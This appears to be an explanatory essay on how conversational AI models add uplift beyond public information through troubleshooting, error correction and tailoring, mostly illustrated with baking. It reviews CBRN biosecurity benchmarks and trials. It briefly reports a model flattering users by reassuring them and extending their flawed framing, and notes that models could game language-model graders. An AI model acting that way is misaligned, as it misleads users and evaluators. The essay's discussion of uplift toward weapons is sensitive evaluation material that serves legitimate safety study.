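# Interactive troubleshooting and error correction by AI models as help beyond public information

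## Why public facts do not settle how much an answer helps

People often use conversational AI models to find out why something went wrong. Suppose two people bake from the same bread recipe, and both loaves come out dense and gummy. The first baker rereads the recipe, finds no mistake and tries again in the same way. The second describes the loaf to a friend who bakes, and the friend asks how warm the kitchen was and whether the dough had doubled before baking. The kitchen was cold, and the dough had barely grown in the hour the recipe prescribes. The friend advises waiting until the dough doubles, however long that takes. The second baker's next loaf will probably be better, even though many cookbooks explain that cold dough rises slowly and the first baker could have looked it up.

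A conversational model can stand in for the friend. It is a computer program, usually a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text how to produce more text. The user types messages and the model replies to each one based on the conversation so far, so a remark like "it sat for an hour but hardly grew" changes the next reply. A recipe, manual, research paper or recorded lesson is static information, meaning that it cannot respond to the reader. A video may show the feel of good dough better than any typed reply could, but it cannot adapt to what happened in the viewer's kitchen.

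Developers also train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) prints pairs of replies to dangerous requests, in which an early version of GPT-4 answered and the released version apologised and declined. Refusals also turn away the many people who have good reasons to ask about a hazardous subject. Whether refusing is still the better choice depends partly on how much the answer would have added to what the person could find anyway.

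### The availability argument and the reply to it

According to the availability argument, declining a request prevents nothing if the facts are already public. The blogger 1a3orn argued this forcefully in the late-2023 essay *Propaganda or Science*, which reviews the evidence that language models could help someone make a biological weapon. The essay rests on two principles. Under the "Principle of Substitution", anyone who thinks a model's answers are dangerous should have evidence that the model provides something people cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. Under the "Blocker Principle", they should also have evidence that missing information is what holds people back. 1a3orn points out that the obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably refined uranium rather than physics, so it makes more sense to control the uranium than to censor the textbooks.

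Together the two principles make a strong case against refusing. A refusal withholds help from every honest asker but stops nobody, because a determined person either finds the same text in a few minutes or lacks materials, money or equipment that no text can supply.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give the scholarly version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask about marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what existing technologies already allow, and use a model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia as an example of no added risk. They are more careful than people who invoke the argument in passing. They judged six of the seven misuse studies they examined incomplete as evidence of added risk, and they concluded that research was too limited to say how large that risk is, not that it is zero.

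Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also takes the argument into account. It lists the counterfactual impact of a model's actions among the factors to weigh, giving a request for freely available information as an example. The same list includes the probability and severity of harm, so availability matters but does not decide the question by itself.

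An answer can include something that isn't public even when all the facts it relies on are. The first baker could have found an accurate list of reasons why bread comes out dense: old yeast, too much flour, water hot enough to kill the yeast, a short rise, a short bake. Someone would still have to select the cause that fits this loaf, check the recipe against it and decide what to change first. Nobody had reason to publish that work beforehand, because the loaf did not yet exist.

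Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) start from the same worry in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They argue that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgment a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons into a coherent plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* grants that such information is already on the internet, but says that models let novices find it and put it in context faster than they could with search alone. It also notes that models can now give tailored advice in real time by video and audio.

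Four kinds of help go beyond the facts:

- Troubleshooting is finding out why an attempt failed and what to change, from what the user reports, as the friend did with the cold kitchen.
- Error correction is finding and repairing mistakes or gaps in written instructions, such as a recipe that lists salt among the ingredients and never tells the baker to add it.
- Tailoring changes general instructions to suit one person's skill, equipment and materials, for instance an oven that runs hot or a flour that absorbs more water.
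- Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but rarely or never put into words, like the feel of dough after enough kneading.

1a3orn anticipated part of this reply. Some researchers had conceded that the information was available elsewhere but argued that models matter because they make it easier to access and understand. 1a3orn rewrote their paragraph for an imaginary world in which web search arrived only in 2020, replacing language models with "Google search". The new version reads just as well, but few people would conclude from it that search should be illegal.

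The comparison with search engines works against an argument based on convenience alone, but it does not show that search engines added nothing. They very likely made people more likely to succeed at many tasks, including some harmful ones, and societies kept them because the benefits were far greater. The comparison therefore bears on how large a gain must be to justify a refusal. How large the gain from a conversational model is remains an open factual question.

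### Uplift, and what to compare the model with

The usual name for this gain is uplift: the rise in a person's chance of completing a task with a model, compared with the same person using only other available resources. Written as a formula, with P for probability,

U = P(success with model and internet) − P(success with internet alone).

Suppose that 60 in 100 beginners bake a decent loaf by their third attempt with search engines and videos, and that 75 in 100 do so with a model as well. Then U is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points, even though both groups could read the same public facts. The availability argument implies that U will be close to zero whenever the facts are public. That may well be true of a request for a single date or a boiling point, but for a task that takes several attempts it is a guess that a trial can test. U can also fall below zero if a model confidently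 gives people wrong advice.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. Ratios and differences can rank the same gains in opposite orders. Going from 60 to 75 successes in 100 is a gain of 15 points and a ratio of 1.25, while going from 1 to 4 in 100 is a gain of 3 points and a ratio of 4. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible. The difference stays finite and shows how many more people succeed, which is easier to interpret when the starting chance is tiny.

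They also recommend testing the model alone, as well as people alone and people with the model. Without the model-only test, researchers cannot tell whether the person and the model achieved something together or the person merely passed on the model's output.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting uses of the word "uplift". In a paper from the research organisation RAND, it means any rise in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute associates uplift studies with harmful tasks, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means a change in performance from one model version to the next. A headline figure for uplift is hard to interpret without knowing which meaning applies.

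The second term of the formula needs as much care as the first. If the comparison group had only a sheet of instructions, the model's measured benefit would include everything people could have found in an afternoon of searching. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made a fair comparison in a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All participants could use ordinary web resources, including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and half could also use language models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so a trial without video would have considerably overstated how much the models helped.

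Hong and colleagues let participants read discussion forums but blocked them from posting, emailing or messaging. This restriction separates static help from interactive help. An old forum thread about dense bread is static, but a new post describing this morning's loaf may bring a reply from an experienced baker, which would give the comparison group interactive troubleshooting too. Gupta and colleagues include community forums among the public tools in their definition of uplift, though the participants without a model in their experiment used a traditional search engine.

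If the trial's baseline were a human expert on call, a model might add little or nothing, and the trial would measure how well the model replaces an expert. That comparison makes sense for a student with a good supervisor, but not for someone who has no expert to ask or who could not describe the project to one without alarming them. The same answer can therefore help one user a great deal and another hardly at all.

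An "internet alone" comparison group is also becoming harder to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants can use a commercial model at home after the session. Some developers specify "2023 level online resources" for the comparison group. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had their comparison group use a search setting that leaves out Google's AI summaries.

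Letting the baseline drift can also hide a large increase in how much models help. If the comparison group for each new model already has last year's model, each may add only a little, but many small increases can add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens this to the frog in slowly heating water.

Tests that put one question to a model and grade the reply do not measure U. Zhang and colleagues note that such tests could understate what people can do over hours of conversation, when they can check several models against one another and refine a plan. The tests may also overstate it, since a model that can produce the right answer is of limited use to someone who does not know what to ask.

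### Where the claim came from

Several publications in the first half of 2023 suggested that language models might help in this way. In March, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* described work by red teamers, outside experts whom OpenAI had recruited to look for dangerous behaviour. They researched a set of questions about weapons using GPT-4 and traditional search engines, and finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" in a form that a non-expert could follow. The red teamers added that someone planning harm might benefit from the model's criticism of their plans, an early description of error correction. They also found that many replies were wrong or too vague to use. The comparison was informal, and it measured how fast experts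 gathered information, not whether a novice would succeed at a task.

In June 2023, Soice, Rocha and colleagues reported on a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (dual-use means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had an hour to see whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots supplied a good deal of relevant information, and one group met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified the most dangerous biological agents, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

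The exercise does not support that conclusion. It had no control group, so it cannot show what similar students would have found in an hour of searching. The participants could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes the chatbots' contribution even harder to isolate. Soice and colleagues call it a "qualitative classroom exercise" and mention that the students did not have time to have a chatbot take them through a protocol. Nobody attempted any laboratory work, so the students had no failed experiment to troubleshoot.

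1a3orn's main criticism in *Propaganda or Science* is that the paper had no control group. 1a3orn also reported that a few searches turned up most of the alarming material. The criticism is fair, but the searches are not a control group either, because 1a3orn had already read the paper and, unlike a novice, knew what to look for.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, also from June, argued without running an experiment that language models, unlike search engines, can combine many sources, adapt complex material to a non-expert, and raise considerations the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink also predicted that models would become laboratory assistants able to troubleshoot experiments.

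Sandbrink's most telling example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose lead scientist had the relevant written protocols but still failed at a laboratory step. Sandbrink suggests that the scientist might have succeeded with tailored instructions and troubleshooting help. The case shows that written information is not always enough, but it is conjecture that a chatbot would have made the difference, and Sandbrink acknowledges that the cult also failed for other reasons.

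Sandbrink raised an effect that the formula for U leaves out. If an assistant makes a difficult feat look achievable, more people may try it, so the number of successes can rise even when each person's chance of success stays the same.

None of these demonstrations and arguments measured uplift. Sandbrink described the risks as "still largely speculative" and left open whether the models available then taught hazardous subjects any better than a search engine did. Sandbrink also called for careful studies of how much models add to what people can do with the internet, and controlled trials followed, with mixed results.

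## Working out why an attempt failed

Troubleshooting with a model is usually a repeated back-and-forth. A baker who has just taken a dense loaf out of the oven, for example, would work through the problem with the model much as they would with a friend who bakes.

1. The baker describes the symptom: the dough barely rose and the loaf weighs like a brick.
2. The model lists causes that could produce it. Three likely ones are dead yeast, water so hot that it killed good yeast, and too little time for the dough to rise.
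3. The model asks for an observation that would tell these causes apart. It might suggest stirring some of the same yeast into warm sugar water, because live yeast makes foam.
4. The baker reports what happened, and the model revises its ranking of the causes.
5. The model proposes one change, such as a new packet of yeast, and advises leaving the rest of the recipe alone.
6. The baker tries again. If the loaf is still dense, the new failure becomes the next symptom.

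Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell which change worked. A baker who replaces the yeast, cools the water and doubles the rising time all at once may well get good bread, but won't know which change did it. That hardly matters for bread, but it matters more when each change costs money, or when one change makes things worse and hides the benefit of the others.

### What one observation is worth

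Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows why the question in step 3 is so useful. Suppose that before any test the chance of dead yeast is 0.5, of water that was too hot 0.3, and of too little time 0.2. Suppose also that the sugar water stays flat with probability 0.9 if the yeast is dead and 0.1 otherwise. (These numbers are invented for the example.) The baker tries it and sees no foam. Then

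P(dead yeast | no foam) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

The second 0.5 in the denominator is the combined chance of the other two causes. The same sum for every cause and both results gives this table:

| Cause | Before the test | After no foam | After foam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead yeast | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Water too hot | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Too little time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

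Without the test, the baker's best single change is to buy new yeast, which is the right fix half the time. After the test, which takes a few minutes and a cup of sugar water, the best change is new yeast if there was no foam and cooler water if there was. The two results are equally likely here, so the test raises the baker's chance of picking the right change for the next loaf from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.72.

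Some other questions would not have helped. If all three causes make the inside of the loaf gummy equally often, asking whether it is gummy leaves their probabilities unchanged. A weak troubleshooter can ask many such questions and sound thorough. A chatbot doesn't need to write out any arithmetic to do better, but it does need to ask questions whose answers would change the advice.

### Where the loop breaks

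The example assumed that the baker did the foam test properly. Suppose the loaf actually failed because the baker mistakes scalding water for warm, and the baker makes the sugar water from the same hot tap. Good yeast now dies in the cup as it did in the dough, so the chance of no foam given hot water is 0.9 instead of 0.1. A flat cup then raises the probability of dead yeast only to about 0.61 and leaves hot water at about 0.36. A model that hasn't been told about the tap will still treat the yeast as 90% likely to be dead and tell the baker to buy a new packet, which the hot water will also kill.

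Poor descriptions do more damage when the model accepts them without question. Anthropic reported this weakness in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document describing the model's tests. In biology exercises with expert and non-expert testers, the model tended to extend whatever framing the user supplied, so weak questions got weak answers. It also reassured users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, then readily revised its plans when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Anthropic ran these exercises on a version trained to be helpful without refusing. It suspects the faults are somewhat worse in that version, but it saw similar ones in the ordinary model.

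A correct diagnosis can look wrong when there are several faults at once. If the yeast is dead and the rising time is also too short, replacing only the yeast still gives a dense loaf. The baker may then conclude that the old yeast was fine and go back to using it. The calculation above using Bayes' rule doesn't account for this, because its three probabilities add up to 1, which rules out two causes acting together.

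When attempts are slow or expensive, someone who changes one thing at a time may run out of time or money before finding the cause. A loaf of bread takes an afternoon, but someone trying to get a pear tree to fruit has one attempt a year. In such cases it makes more sense to fix every plausible cause at once, even though they won't learn which change mattered.

The worst case is probably a cause that nobody listed. If the kitchen scale has started to read 20% low, the evidence will keep shifting probability among yeast, water and time, though none of them is the cause. AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a recent set of experiments described in the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), put seven models in nearly this position. The models were connected to two automated laboratories, where they proposed mixtures, for instance to match a target colour, received real measurements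 and chose the next mixture. In some runs the equipment began to dispense the wrong volumes partway through, and nobody told the model.

The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 runs where the fault had a real effect. One of Anthropic's Claude models repeated an old mixture, as a good technician would, saw a clearly different result and inferred that the system had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, also noticed that the results no longer agreed, but attributed this to noise and never recovered. Google's Gemini, which had the best score for finding good mixtures under normal conditions, did not recover in any of its three runs. Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, but they show that a model can notice the crucial symptom and still fail to make the right revision, and that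 a model that is good at improving a mixture may not be good at finding out why it stopped working.

### Why diagnosis matters more when several things are wrong

The example of a single loaf understates how much troubleshooting can help, because most difficult tasks take several attempts and involve more than one problem. The following calculation illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a task has k hidden faults and succeeds only once all of them are gone. After each failed attempt, the person has a chance d of finding and fixing one fault. Removing one fault then takes 1/d failures on average, removing all of them takes k/d, and the successful attempt comes on top:

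expected number of attempts = 1 + k/d.

With three faults, someone who rereads the instructions and guesses might have d = 0.2 and would need 16 attempts on average. Someone with a good troubleshooter might have d = 0.6 and would need 6.

Few people make 16 attempts, so the chance of succeeding before they give up matters more. To succeed by the sixth attempt, a person must fix all three faults after no more than five failures. The chance of this is about 6% when d is 0.2 and about 68% when d is 0.6.

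| | d = 0.2 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts, one fault | 6 | 2.7 |
| Expected attempts, three faults | 16 | 6 |
| Success within six attempts, one fault | 67% | 99% |
| Success within six attempts, three faults | 6% | 68% |

Persistence nearly makes up for poor diagnosis when there is one fault, since two in three unaided people succeed within six tries, but not when there are three. If the flour runs out after four loaves, the chance of success with three faults falls to 0.8% for an unaided person and 22% for someone with the better troubleshooter, so both will probably fail.

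By the uplift formula, better diagnosis adds 62 percentage points here (68 minus 6). No fact in the calculation is secret. The two people differ only in how often a failure leads to a repair, which the availability argument doesn't account for.

The calculation favors the troubleshooter in a few ways, though. It ignores the new faults that confident bad advice can introduce. It also keeps d constant, although the last fault is often the hardest to find and people learn as they go. Most importantly, the jump from 0.2 to 0.6 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on how well models actually diagnose faults. If a model raised d only to 0.25, the expected number of attempts would drop from 16 to 13 and the chance of success within six would rise from 6% to about 10%, a difference that a small trial could easily miss.

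### How models score on troubleshooting tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is meant to measure this ability in practical virology. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, describes the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* (April 2025). Each question presents a laboratory situation, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers methods with dual-use potential but leaves out material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

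Sixty-eight virologists, with just under six years of research experience on average, wrote more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that they had internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median expert, dates from February 2024, more than a year before the comparison was published.

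The experts' average score of 22.1% looks oddly low for a test of everyday skills. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer records what a few virologists agreed on, and that a single virologist, who knows the habits of one or two laboratories, is worse at predicting this consensus than expected. Models come closer to it because they learn from papers, forums and patents across the whole field. That seems plausible, but it means the gap between models and experts partly measures agreement with a consensus. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and it isn't obvious that the models were wrong.

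The availability argument depends less on the comparison with experts than on how SecureBio chose the questions. SecureBio kept only problems that non-experts with a search engine failed to solve, and o3 solved more than two in five of them. So on some practical problems, a model gives help that an ordinary search doesn't. The test can't show what share of the problems in a real project are like this, because SecureBio threw out the easy ones.

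Newer models have surpassed those scores. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. The same version scored 56.2% on a related test of routine molecular biology, again higher than every expert, so the skill isn't limited to virology. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 lists scores of 58% for that model, 59% for Claude Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5.

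Differences of a few points between models mean little. Under Anthropic's older version of the test, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, the reverse of their order under the updated version. Progress may also have slowed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) found that OpenAI's newest flagship did better than earlier models on some biology benchmarks and worse on others, with no distinct jump.

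The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) has found a similar lead for models over experts. It wrote open-ended questions about common problems in biology and chemistry experiments and gave them to both groups. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), a model first beat the experts in mid-2024, every frontier model AISI tested could do so by late 2025, and the best were up to 90% better than the experts.

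That last figure is a relative difference between scores, not the share of problems the models fixed or a gap in percentage points. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions, so a score 90% higher would be about 84%. By the same measure, o3 did 98% better than the virologists on the VCT but still got more than half the questions wrong. In AISI's tests, other language models graded the answers, and AISI says it is still working on how to check such graders. A model could gain some marks by writing the kind of answer that a grading model tends to score highly. This might inflate the models' lead, but it is unlikely to explain all of a lead this large.

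AISI also tested models on questions with photographs, about problems such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. Until mid-2025, models gave far worse answers than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory would have. Then they did better than the experts, who had scored between 42% and 64% depending on the task.

A newer benchmark, BioBasicsBench, tests the more basic skill of reading raw results. OpenAI announced it on 6 November 2026 in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. (A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle liquids, cells or chemicals.) OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from published figures may not reflect how messy ordinary results are, because scientists pick clear images for their papers. OpenAI and the enzyme design company Ligo drew 100 routine tasks from real experiments, using microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies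 and instrument readings. The model has to read the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

DeepTech reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points with a high allowance for reasoning, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. Astra's remaining mistakes are of a kind that would mislead a troubleshooter. In one task it correctly saw that the samples fell into two patterns, but it matched the patterns to the wrong samples and picked the wrong colony. In a colony-counting task, it missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't make the model's judgement reliable in a laboratory, and says the model still needs to get better at reading images, checking controls and taking account of the experimental context.

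A count that is 12% off may not matter, but a swapped label could send the user back to step 2 with a false symptom, and even excellent reasoning after that might not help.

### What the author of the question has already done

Written tests start partway through the troubleshooting loop, because a virologist who writes a question about a failed experiment has already noticed that it failed, decided which details matter and described them in the right words. A similar question about bread would be "The dough grew by a quarter in an hour at 17 °C, and the yeast foamed in warm water. What should the baker change?" Anyone who can write that has nearly solved the problem. A beginner is more likely to write "my bread is bad", or to write nothing because they don't know that the loaf should be lighter.

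Tests that use a written protocol with a planted mistake start even later in the troubleshooting process, because the model begins with the information that the protocol contains an error. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) lists several such tests.

SecureBio partly accepted the objection that asking such detailed questions already takes expertise. But it replied that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the places where virologists think people are most likely to get stuck without experienced help. This answers part of the objection, since a beginner who follows a tutorial will reach the hard step. But people ask for help only with problems they notice, and a beginner who mistakes a failure for a success will go on to the next step without asking.

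Conversation can make up for some of this. A model can ask how warm the kitchen was, or ask for a photograph and point out something the baker didn't think worth mentioning. A test limited to one question and one answer doesn't measure this. AISI tried to get closer to real use by wording its image questions the way a novice would ask for advice, but someone had already decided when to take the picture.

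Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, came close to measuring how much that kind of pointing helps. They work at Gamow Labs, a startup that offers to produce test tasks like those in the paper, so they have an interest in showing that models still fall short. They built 20 tasks from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The model receives everything the laboratory had on file when it made a decision, with no hint about what matters, and must commit to a next step. Each task has 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria, which depend on what the laboratory actually decided.

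The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each passed about 41% of the criteria. Overall, the five models tested passed 47% of the criteria about identifying what something is and 21% of those about choosing, committing or ranking. No model passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Part of the shortfall may be reasonable disagreement, since a laboratory's choice isn't always the only good one.

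Reilly and colleagues then added one sentence to each of five tasks in which every model had made the wrong decision. The sentence pointed to evidence that GPT-6 Astra already had, without giving the answer, and Astra got all five decisions right. In one task, four of the five models had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. The added sentence there was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", and Astra's score rose from 20% to 75%. The foam test relies on the same principle, which Astra could apply once prompted. Each hinted task ran only once, so luck may explain a little of the gain, but luck alone is unlikely to explain five correct decisions out of five.

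If this holds more widely, expert-written questions overstate what a beginner would get from the same model, because the expert unintentionally includes the hint in the question. This also fits Anthropic's observation that the users who caught errors were the ones who knew how to push back. An experienced user can ask which test would distinguish between two causes. A beginner can learn this general habit without knowing anything about yeast, so the disadvantage needn't be permanent.

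Newer evaluations have the model run and troubleshoot an experiment itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a simulated laboratory project, nominally several weeks long, with harmless organisms. GPT-6.2 Astra had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, interpret the data and recover from experimental mistakes, with no guidance after the run started. This tests the whole process, including noticing that something has gone wrong. But because no user is involved, it can't show whether a chatbot would help a person whose experiment had failed. Trials with novices at a real bench have given less impressive results than scores on written tests would suggest.

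## Finding and repairing errors in written instructions

In the bread examples so far, the recipe was assumed to be correct. If the recipe itself is wrong, a baker who follows it carefully will fail every time until somebody finds and fixes the mistake in the text.

A model can look for mistakes in written instructions before the first attempt or after a failure. In practice this overlaps with troubleshooting, because a person with a ruined batch seldom knows whether the problem was the recipe, the oven or their own technique.

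### How public instructions fail their readers

Muffin recipes go wrong in most of the ways that instructions can. Some leave out a step, and others give a wrong quantity because the writer dropped a digit or made a mistake converting cups to grams. Some don't say whether the oven temperature is for a fan oven, which bakes faster at 200 °C than an oven without a fan, because the writer never thought to mention it. Two versions of the same recipe may disagree about the baking powder, with no sign of which one anybody tested. Some recipes are false, either because the writer copied them without baking them or because a jealous cook left something out on purpose.

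An experienced baker repairs most of this almost without noticing. A beginner follows the text as it stands.

Scientific protocols, the written procedures for experiments, have similar faults. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, describe software that turns written protocols into tasks for laboratory machines and people. They sort protocol errors into four kinds: a wrong value or material, a missing step, two steps that contradict each other, and an instruction too vague to follow, such as adding "an appropriate amount" of a liquid. Researchers usually fill in unstated details, so two people may carry out the same protocol differently. A machine follows a wrong instruction exactly as written, and a newcomer to the field is likely to do the same.

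Sometimes the missing detail is recorded elsewhere. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) note in *LABBench2* that the main text of most research papers gives an incomplete account of the work. Detailed methods may be in supplementary files, which follow no standard format.

Scholars of terrorism have reached a related conclusion about manuals that extremists share online. Michael Kenney argued in *Beyond the Internet* (2010) that these manuals convey abstract technical knowledge but not the practical know-how gained from experience, and that they have served untrained readers poorly. Anne Stenersen's *"Bomb-Making for Beginners"* (2013) described an online course in which instructors answered students' questions, which a manual cannot do. The course is evidence that its organisers saw a gap in the manuals, but weaker evidence that live teaching closed it.

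### One repair, step by step

Suppose a recipe for twelve muffins lists 250 g of flour, 3 teaspoons of baking powder, 100 g of sugar, an egg, 60 ml of oil and 24 ml of milk. The baker is to stir everything together until just combined, leaving some lumps, then spoon the batter into twelve cases and bake it for 20 minutes. A careful repair would go like this:

1. Detect an inconsistency. The recipe calls for a batter that the baker can spoon, but 24 ml of milk in that much flour makes a stiff, crumbly dough.
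2. Infer the purpose of the step. The milk wets the flour and makes the mixture loose enough to rise.
3. Propose a fix. With 240 ml of milk the batter would be about right, and a missing zero explains how the mistake arose.
4. Check the effect on later steps. The new quantity fills twelve cases and suits the baking time.
5. Leave sound steps alone. The lumps look like a mistake, but they are deliberate, because beating the batter smooth makes muffins tough.

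More than one change would resolve the contradiction. Cutting the flour to 25 g would also bring flour and milk into proportion, but the mixture would be a sweet, oily liquid. The purpose of the milk and the need to fill twelve cases rule out that fix.

LabCompiler automates much the same procedure. A language model proposes the smallest change it can justify, and the software compares the new version with the original to check that the defect is gone and the rest is intact. If the check fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again, up to 12 times. If the text doesn't contain enough information to settle a question, the software is meant to leave it open for a person instead of guessing. It also records each change with the evidence for it.

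### Naming the step that caused a failure

The best-known test of this skill is ProtocolQA, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024. Each question is based on a published protocol with a serious error added. It describes the bad result and asks what change would fix it. A similar question about a muffin recipe would describe dry, crumbly muffins and ask which line to change.

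The test is multiple choice in its original form. For the 108 public questions, Li and colleagues list scores of 79% for humans, 53% for GPT-4o (a leading model of 2024) and 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol (which OpenAI released in July 2026). LabCompiler scored 86%.

A list of options makes a question easier, though, because one of them is the answer, and a person with a failed experiment has no such list. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI turned 108 ProtocolQA questions into short-answer questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 43.5%. The two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol may have differed in other ways, but most of the drop from 83% probably comes from removing the options. OpenAI also tested 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, and it uses their 80th-percentile score, 54%, as its benchmark. About four in five of the scientists scored no higher than that.

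OpenAI built a second test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online. Each protocol has three questions about a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. On this test, the model scored above the expert baseline, which came from 12 scientists.

| Test | Form of answer | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
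| ProtocolQA | multiple choice | 83% | 79% (overall score) |
| ProtocolQA | own words | 43.5% | 54% (80th percentile) |
| TroubleshootingBench | own words | 48.0% | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

The model scored about the same on the two short-answer tests, and slightly higher on the one using unpublished protocols. The experts' score changed more, perhaps because each expert was reading another laboratory's private methods. If the model had mainly been recalling published protocols, its score should have dropped on the unpublished ones. The questions may differ in difficulty, so this is only mild evidence that such answers do more than repeat public text.

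Scores for newer OpenAI models are harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passed the company's thresholds on three of its four tests of practical laboratory skill, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. But OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model, and Astra refused more often on some of these tests than earlier models did. OpenAI therefore attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training rather than ability.

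The successor test, ProtocolQA2, has 125 tasks with longer protocols and no multiple-choice options. Sometimes the model has to find the error in a full published document. Laurent and colleagues had experts plant in each protocol one error that would cause a clear failure. The prompt limits the model to one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several possible changes. This makes answers easier to grade, but it leaves out a difficulty for real users, who may get five suggestions and have to pick one.

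In *Operon-S1*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task) without internet access. It named the right cause and fix for 75.8% of 62 questions held out of development. Added checks corrected five answers and made one right answer wrong, which raised the score to 82.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Their analysis of wrong answers is more useful than the totals. Of the 1,060 graded answers to the other half of the questions, 280 were wrong. Most of these blamed a step that stood out but was standard, placed the fault at the wrong step, or used only part of the evidence from the experiment's controls (the comparison samples that show whether a method worked).

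The mistakes also clustered in 14 of the 62 questions, which produced 191 of the wrong answers. The agent was wrong on those questions about four times in five, so asking the same model again would be poor protection against errors there.

### Planted errors and errors that students made

Li and colleagues' task is closer to proofreading than either version of ProtocolQA is. The model receives a flawed protocol with no description of what went wrong, and must find the error, classify it and fix it without damaging the rest of the protocol.

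The test includes 2,000 errors planted in sound protocols, 500 of each kind, and 259 errors from protocols written by student teams for iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, with corrections by experts. A complete repair earns full marks and a partly correct one earns half. A repair earns nothing if the defect remains or if the model introduces a serious new error, which makes this one of the few tests that penalise false corrections. Two language models graded the repairs. Human experts rescored 30% of the responses, and their average scores were within two points of the models'.

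| Planted error | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory steps | 55.3 | 56.2 | 72.4 |
| Wrong value or material | 52.6 | 61.2 | 63.9 |
| Missing step | 39.0 | 38.9 | 44.4 |
| Vague instruction | 26.8 | 25.3 | 35.3 |

Claude Opus 5's repair scores averaged about 45 out of 100 across the four kinds, so at most about 45% of its repairs were complete, far too few for reliable editing.

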